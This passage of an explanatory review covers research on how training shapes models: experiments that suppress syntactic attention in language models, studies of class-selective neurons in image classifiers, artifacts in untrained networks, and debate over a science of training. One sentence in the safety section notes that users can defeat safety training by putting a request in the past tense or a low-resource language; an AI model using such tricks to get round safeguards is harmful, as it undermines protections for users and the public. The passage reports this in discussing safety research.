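Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words, and γ is the highest attention that any head gives to the pair, added over both directions. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds.

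| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the model's grammar did not suddenly improve. When they changed the point at which syntactic attention began, the sudden improvement still followed it. This is much better evidence of a causal link than the original timing.

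Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the suppressed models still scored well above 50 per cent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the information they need. Promoting the structure did not clearly improve grammar, and it made the models worse at predicting words. The standard errors on BLiMP are as large as 5 points, so the suppressed models' apparent decline from 67 to 62 may be due to chance.

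The penalty may also have suppressed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The models' grammatical performance may have suffered because they used nearby words less in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalizing attention to equally close but unlinked words would help separate the two explanations.

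The timing experiments had another unexpected result. When the penalty was on, the loss had its own sudden drop at about step 6,000, well before the usual one. Around then, the models began to make better use of long stretches of context, so the researchers suggest that they were learning a different strategy, one that normally competes with syntactic attention. What happened after the penalty ended depended on when it ended:

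- Ending it at step 3,000 made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly than usual, and slightly lowered the loss at step 100,000.
- Ending it during the drop at step 6,000 produced the worst models.
- Ending it later meant that the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred, but the damage to the models' scores was limited.

A late release does limited damage, which suggests that a model can do without a sudden rise in syntactic attention, though it may still acquire some gradually.

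The advantage of brief suppression was no longer significant by step 300,000. Measured by CKA late in training, the briefly suppressed models were about as similar to unaltered models as unaltered models from different seeds were to one another. But their output probabilities still differed from those of unaltered models by more than the difference between seeds, another difference in behaviour that CKA did not detect.

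### Class-selective neurons

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one category, which makes them look like an obvious guide to how the network works. A common measure of this is the selectivity index,

(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the neuron's average activation for its favourite category and b is its average for all the others. It is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that responds to one category only. Averages of 3 and 1 give 0.5.

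In 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues disabled individual neurons in trained networks and found that selective neurons were no more important than the rest. Disabling neurons in a trained network can't show whether it had to develop selective ones, so *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) changed selectivity during training. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity index to the loss, with a coefficient that could reward or penalize selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

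| Network | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | From 51.6 to 53.6 per cent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | Down about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy, and a strong one cut it to about 25 per cent.

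A network could reduce the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading each selective response over several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with CCA, which is unaffected by such a rearrangement. Penalized networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to one another, whereas the two similarities would have been equal if the penalty had only rearranged the responses. The penalty also reduced the selectivity of the most selective weighted sums of neurons that the researchers could find. The networks had evidently learned to classify images with less selectivity of any kind.

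Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks develop selective neurons that they seem to barely need. They measured selectivity throughout a 90-epoch training run of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images. It then fell over the next few epochs to a lower, stable level in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

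Disabling the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, though one of the three groups of layers showed this less clearly. Disabling random neurons did about the same damage throughout training, and more than disabling selective ones at every epoch, so the selective neurons mattered less than average even in the first epochs.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity in these layers at different times.

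| Penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, and kept on | Lower accuracy, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5, and kept on | Almost normal accuracy |
| For the first four epochs only | Recovery by epoch 20 |

"On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training" concludes that class selectivity is critical in the first epoch, and that the selective neurons in a finished network are mostly left over from early training. Selectivity may matter early because the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use crude category signals from earlier ones. High CKA between early and late layers in the first epochs is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't establish that the network is linear.

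There is good evidence that selectivity peaks early, but weaker evidence that the network needs this peak, because a network prevented from developing it for four epochs recovered fully. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also reduced accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks naturally learn about the right amount of selectivity, but a strong extra term in the loss may simply disrupt learning at its most sensitive stage, whether it rewards or penalises selectivity.

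### What untrained networks already contain

A structure that looks meaningful may not come from training. Biderman and colleagues cite two examples. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, could look plausible even for networks with random weights. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders could also look plausible for such networks.

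Before training, a language model gives every token its own random vector, so each occurrence of "Tuesday" adds the same pattern to the activations. An autoencoder can pick out that pattern as a feature that responds to "Tuesday". The feature is real, but it reflects a regularity in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

Researchers can identify features that exist before training by including the step-0 checkpoint in their analysis, as Ge and colleagues did with their crosscoders. Such a feature may still become important, since later layers can learn to use it. Only an intervention, such as removing the feature at successive checkpoints, can show whether they do.

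Interpretations can also depend on the choice of inputs. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which BERT neurons seemed to represent simple concepts partly because each dataset covered a narrow range of text. Testing an interpretation on a different kind of text guards against this.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

*Position* argues that a science of AI must explain how training produces a model's behaviour. Its target is the habit of correcting problems only after training. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", for example, OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's bias in place. The paper proposes three signs of progress, in order of difficulty:

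1. **Predicting** a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins.
2. **Intervening** during training when the model is heading somewhere undesirable.
3. **Designing** a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property.

Researchers can already predict a model's final loss from its size and the available compute, but predicting what it will memorize is harder. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tested whether they could predict which sequences a large model would memorize, given the order of its data, without training it fully. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model were better predictors than fully trained smaller models, but the researchers judged the method insufficient, and the 2026 paper still lists the problem as open. One difficulty is that a checkpoint can't have memorized text that the model has not yet been trained on.

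Predictions about memorization in general have been more successful. The Pythia team expected models to memorize text seen late in training more often than text seen earlier. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods, by Lesci and colleagues and by Kuditipudi and colleagues, supported the original prediction. Other findings are hard to reconcile. Some evidence suggests that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, but other evidence suggests that later checkpoints memorize more readily.

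Successful prediction would not prove a causal account because, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge, researchers could fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. Chen and colleagues' work on syntactic attention is an example of intervention. Design is less developed than prediction or intervention. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in the same proportion as official employment figures. Matching the training images to those figures is not enough, and no current training method achieves the result.

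### The case against a science of training

Biderman and colleagues argue that without theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and that what works at one scale is a poor guide to the next. Many engineers would reply that AI has progressed enormously through experiments, benchmarks and later corrections, without much theory, and the paper doesn't dispute that success. Its own history of aviation gives the engineers some support, since the Wright brothers flew using wind tunnel measurements long before there was a full theory of flight.

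Others doubt that a useful theory is possible, because networks are so complex and training is partly random. Much evidence supports this view, since many results change with the seed, the architecture or the learning rate. One reply is that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that even approximate regularities, such as those for the loss, can guide decisions. This is a fair defence of predicting averages, but the sceptics' case remains strongest for individual outcomes, such as which sequences a model will memorize.

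A newer objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, and that people need not understand the results as long as the models improve. Biderman and colleagues respond that this would improve models faster but leave their failures just as poorly understood.

People who work on safety raise the most pressing objection to research on training. Companies are deploying models now, and corrections after training can reduce harm long before anyone can explain why it arose. Proponents of studying training agree that such corrections are often necessary. But they cite evidence that safety training is fragile, since users can sometimes defeat it by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They attribute many recurring failures to the habit of fixing problems afterwards, and want research on training to supplement current safeguards.

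The experiments on syntactic attention and class selectivity measured only language and image performance, so they don't test whether preventing a behaviour during training is more robust than suppressing it later, though this is plausible. Barez and colleagues list forecasting behaviour and intervening in training among the possible safety uses of this research, but caution that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms are adequate for the most serious failures.
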